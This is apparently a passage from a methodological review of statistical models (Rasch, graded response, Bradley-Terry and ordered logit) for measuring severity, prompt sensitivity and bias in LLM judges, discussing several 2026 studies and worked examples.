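A single severity value per model also misses biases that adding a constant to the model's grades wouldn't remove. Relative to their general severity, all nine LLMs more readily applied the overall "hate speech" label, and they were generally stricter on Dehumanize, Violence and Genocide. Reversing the question order made most models more severe, although the change was significant for only four. Severity also differed significantly from the model's usual level in 82 of 126 combinations of model and the group a comment targeted.

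### Changing the instrument or changing the model

When ratings fit the model poorly, followers of Rasch treat this as a fault in the questions or raters and try to correct it there instead of adding parameters to the model. They keep the simple additive model because, if it holds, a comparison of two raters doesn't depend on which comments they graded, and a comparison of two comments doesn't depend on who graded them.

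This makes sense while a developer can still rewrite the rubric. Disordered thresholds may be a sign of a badly worded grade, which an extra parameter would only accommodate. But when the ratings are already in and the aim is to learn how a particular judge behaves, discarding a judge that fits poorly removes the evidence of its behaviour. Sachdeva and Boudol are more flexible in practice than the principle, since they add interaction terms to find out where the LLMs depart from the model.

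Merging grades, the usual remedy for disordered thresholds, can also change how systems rank. If we merge grades 1 and 2 in the comparison of systems A and B and renumber the rest, the means become 2.90 for A and 2.96 for B, and the Rasch ranking reverses. Developers should therefore report the results before and after merging.

### Prompt variants as test items

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to the data instead. It uses a graded response model, which is an ordered logit with an extra parameter for how sharply each test item separates good responses from bad ones. The test items are four versions of the judge's prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Each version has its own thresholds and sharpness, but all four share one latent quality for each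 response.

Choi and colleagues first check a judge's consistency with two measures. *Prompt consistency* is how little the spread of latent quality among responses with the same grade changes between versions of the prompt. The standard deviation of this spread across versions should be below 10% of its average. *Marginal reliability* is the share of variance in the quality estimates that reflects differences between responses rather than uncertainty in the estimates. It should be above 0.7.

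None of the seven judges tested met both standards on all 20 criteria for rating summaries, conversations, general responses and images. GPT-4o, for example, met both on six. On the image criteria, every judge failed the test of prompt consistency, although marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96.

Two other measures compare the judge with people. One divides the judge's gap in latent quality between its highest-graded and lowest-graded responses by the corresponding human gap. This ratio was above 1 for nearly every judge and criterion, and reached 4.40 for image quality. The other is the distance between the judge's distribution of latent quality and the human one. This distance ranged from 0.15 to 0.61.

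These measures can miss a uniform shift in a judge's grades. If a typo made the judge lower every grade by one, the same responses would still share a grade, so prompt consistency would look perfect and the shift would appear only in the thresholds. In the comparison with people, the prior centres latent quality at 0 for both the judge and people, so a uniformly lenient judge would also differ in its thresholds, not in its distribution of quality. Choi and colleagues nevertheless interpret a large distance with a ratio near 1 as leniency or strictness.

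Marginal reliability can also be high when a judge repeats the same mistake under all four prompts, because the model counts the repeated mistake as part of the item's quality. In the image results, the judges had high reliability, but their correlations with human ratings were close to zero. The measure is useful for finding noisy judges, but it can't show that a judge measures what people care about.

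Choi and colleagues suggest using detailed instructions and written reasoning to make a judge less sensitive to the prompt. In their test on conversations, the two together reduced GPT-4o's variation on naturalness from 0.28 to 0.01. But adding reasoning to the detailed instructions made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five criteria, so developers should test the combination on the judge they plan to use.

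### Severity on leaderboards

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, argue that leaderboards should model judge severity instead of collecting more ratings. The case of X and Y supports this, because more ratings from the same judges would only make the developer more certain of the wrong winner. They propose combining a Bradley-Terry model for comparisons with a Rasch model for grades, so that both kinds of data inform one estimate of each system's ability.

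Their evidence from a real leaderboard is weaker. They fitted the model to GPT-4's judgements on MT-Bench and found that it favoured longer responses, with an effect of 0.163 and a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268. The interval for position bias, from −0.253 to 0.076, included zero. They estimate that GPT-4 favoured models from its own provider by 0.411, but give no interval. They also report that the corrections raised those models' scores the most, although removing favouritism should lower them.

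The paper reports no severity estimates. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they ordered about 10% of model pairs differently, but there is no independent evidence of which ranking was right.

They also simulated 30 models under six ways of scheduling comparisons. Their statistical model generally recovered the true ranking from fewer judgements than average scores or win rates did, and the gap was widest when some of the simulated models appeared much more often than others. This fits the argument about unequal exposure to judges, although the size of the benefit depends on the biases in the simulation.

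### Linking prompts through shared criteria

The same linking problem arises between prompts, because Bradley-Terry rewards have no common zero across them. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) provide one by asking the same yes-or-no questions for every prompt. They worked on search results rather than chat responses. An LLM judge first compares the documents for each query, and a Bradley-Terry model turns its preferences into scores. The judge then checks every document against five criteria, such as whether it directly answers the question.

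For each query, they fit a scale and an offset:

shared score = scale × Bradley-Terry score + offset.

The fit makes documents with the same shared score equally likely to pass a given criterion, whichever query they belong to. The scale ranged from 0.86 to 2.72 across the middle 90% of queries, so the same gap in Bradley-Terry scores could represent a difference about three times as large on the shared scale for one query as for another. An offset alone would not have corrected this difference in scale.

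Schmidt and colleagues compared the results with grades from 46 people who hadn't seen the judge's scores. The rank correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795 with the shared scale. This is the strongest evidence for linking among these studies because it uses independent human grades. But the graders answered questions that closely resembled the judge's criteria, which probably made agreement easier. Five criteria may also cover chat responses less well, since a good poem and a good medical answer have less in common than two relevant search results.

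### Testing the assumptions

Dubois and colleagues give all graders the same thresholds, which assumes that a lenient grader is equally lenient at every grade. They don't test this proportional-odds assumption. Suppose people's thresholds are −2, −1, 0 and 2, while a judge's are −3, −1.5, 0.5 and 3. The judge is more lenient at the bottom of the scale and stricter at the top. A single grader effect could be close to zero and miss both differences, even though the judge would grade poor systems higher than people do and good systems lower.

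A developer can check this by fitting a separate yes-or-no model for each threshold and comparing the grader effects across them. If the effects differ, the ordered model should give the judge its own thresholds. That requires enough ratings in every grade, because a judge that never gives a 1 provides no direct evidence of where its lowest threshold lies. The developer can then test whether the extra thresholds are worthwhile by comparing how well the two versions predict held-out grades.

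The models also assume that one number describes quality. Katoch and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation when systems do many different tasks. If system X is better at coding and Y at writing, their order depends on the mix of prompts, even after correcting for severity. Schmidt and colleagues tested the assumption by checking whether answers to different criteria were still correlated after accounting for the shared score. The average correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.12, so one dimension described most of what the criteria had in common. A developer can run the same check on ratings of chat responses for criteria such as correctness and style, and fit separate models if strong correlations remain.

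### When a linear model gives the same answer

A linear mixed model treats grades as interval data, but it can also include effects for judges, systems and items. If both judges grade both X and Y, it ranks Y ahead by 0.58 grades, which agrees with the ordered logit's ranking. Differences in severity cancel because each judge contributes equally to both systems' averages. The linear model also ranks Y first when only the strict judge's grades for X are missing, because the lenient judge has still graded both systems.

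The linear model and the ordered logit are more likely to differ on favouritism. The lenient judge puts Y ahead by 0.48 grades and the strict judge by 0.68, even though neither favours a system. The lenient judge's gap is smaller because more of its grades are already close to 5. With enough data, a linear model would show this 0.20 difference as an interaction between judge and system, while the ordered logit would correctly show none. Before using a linear model to accuse a judge of favouritism, a developer should check whether the interaction remains in an ordered model.
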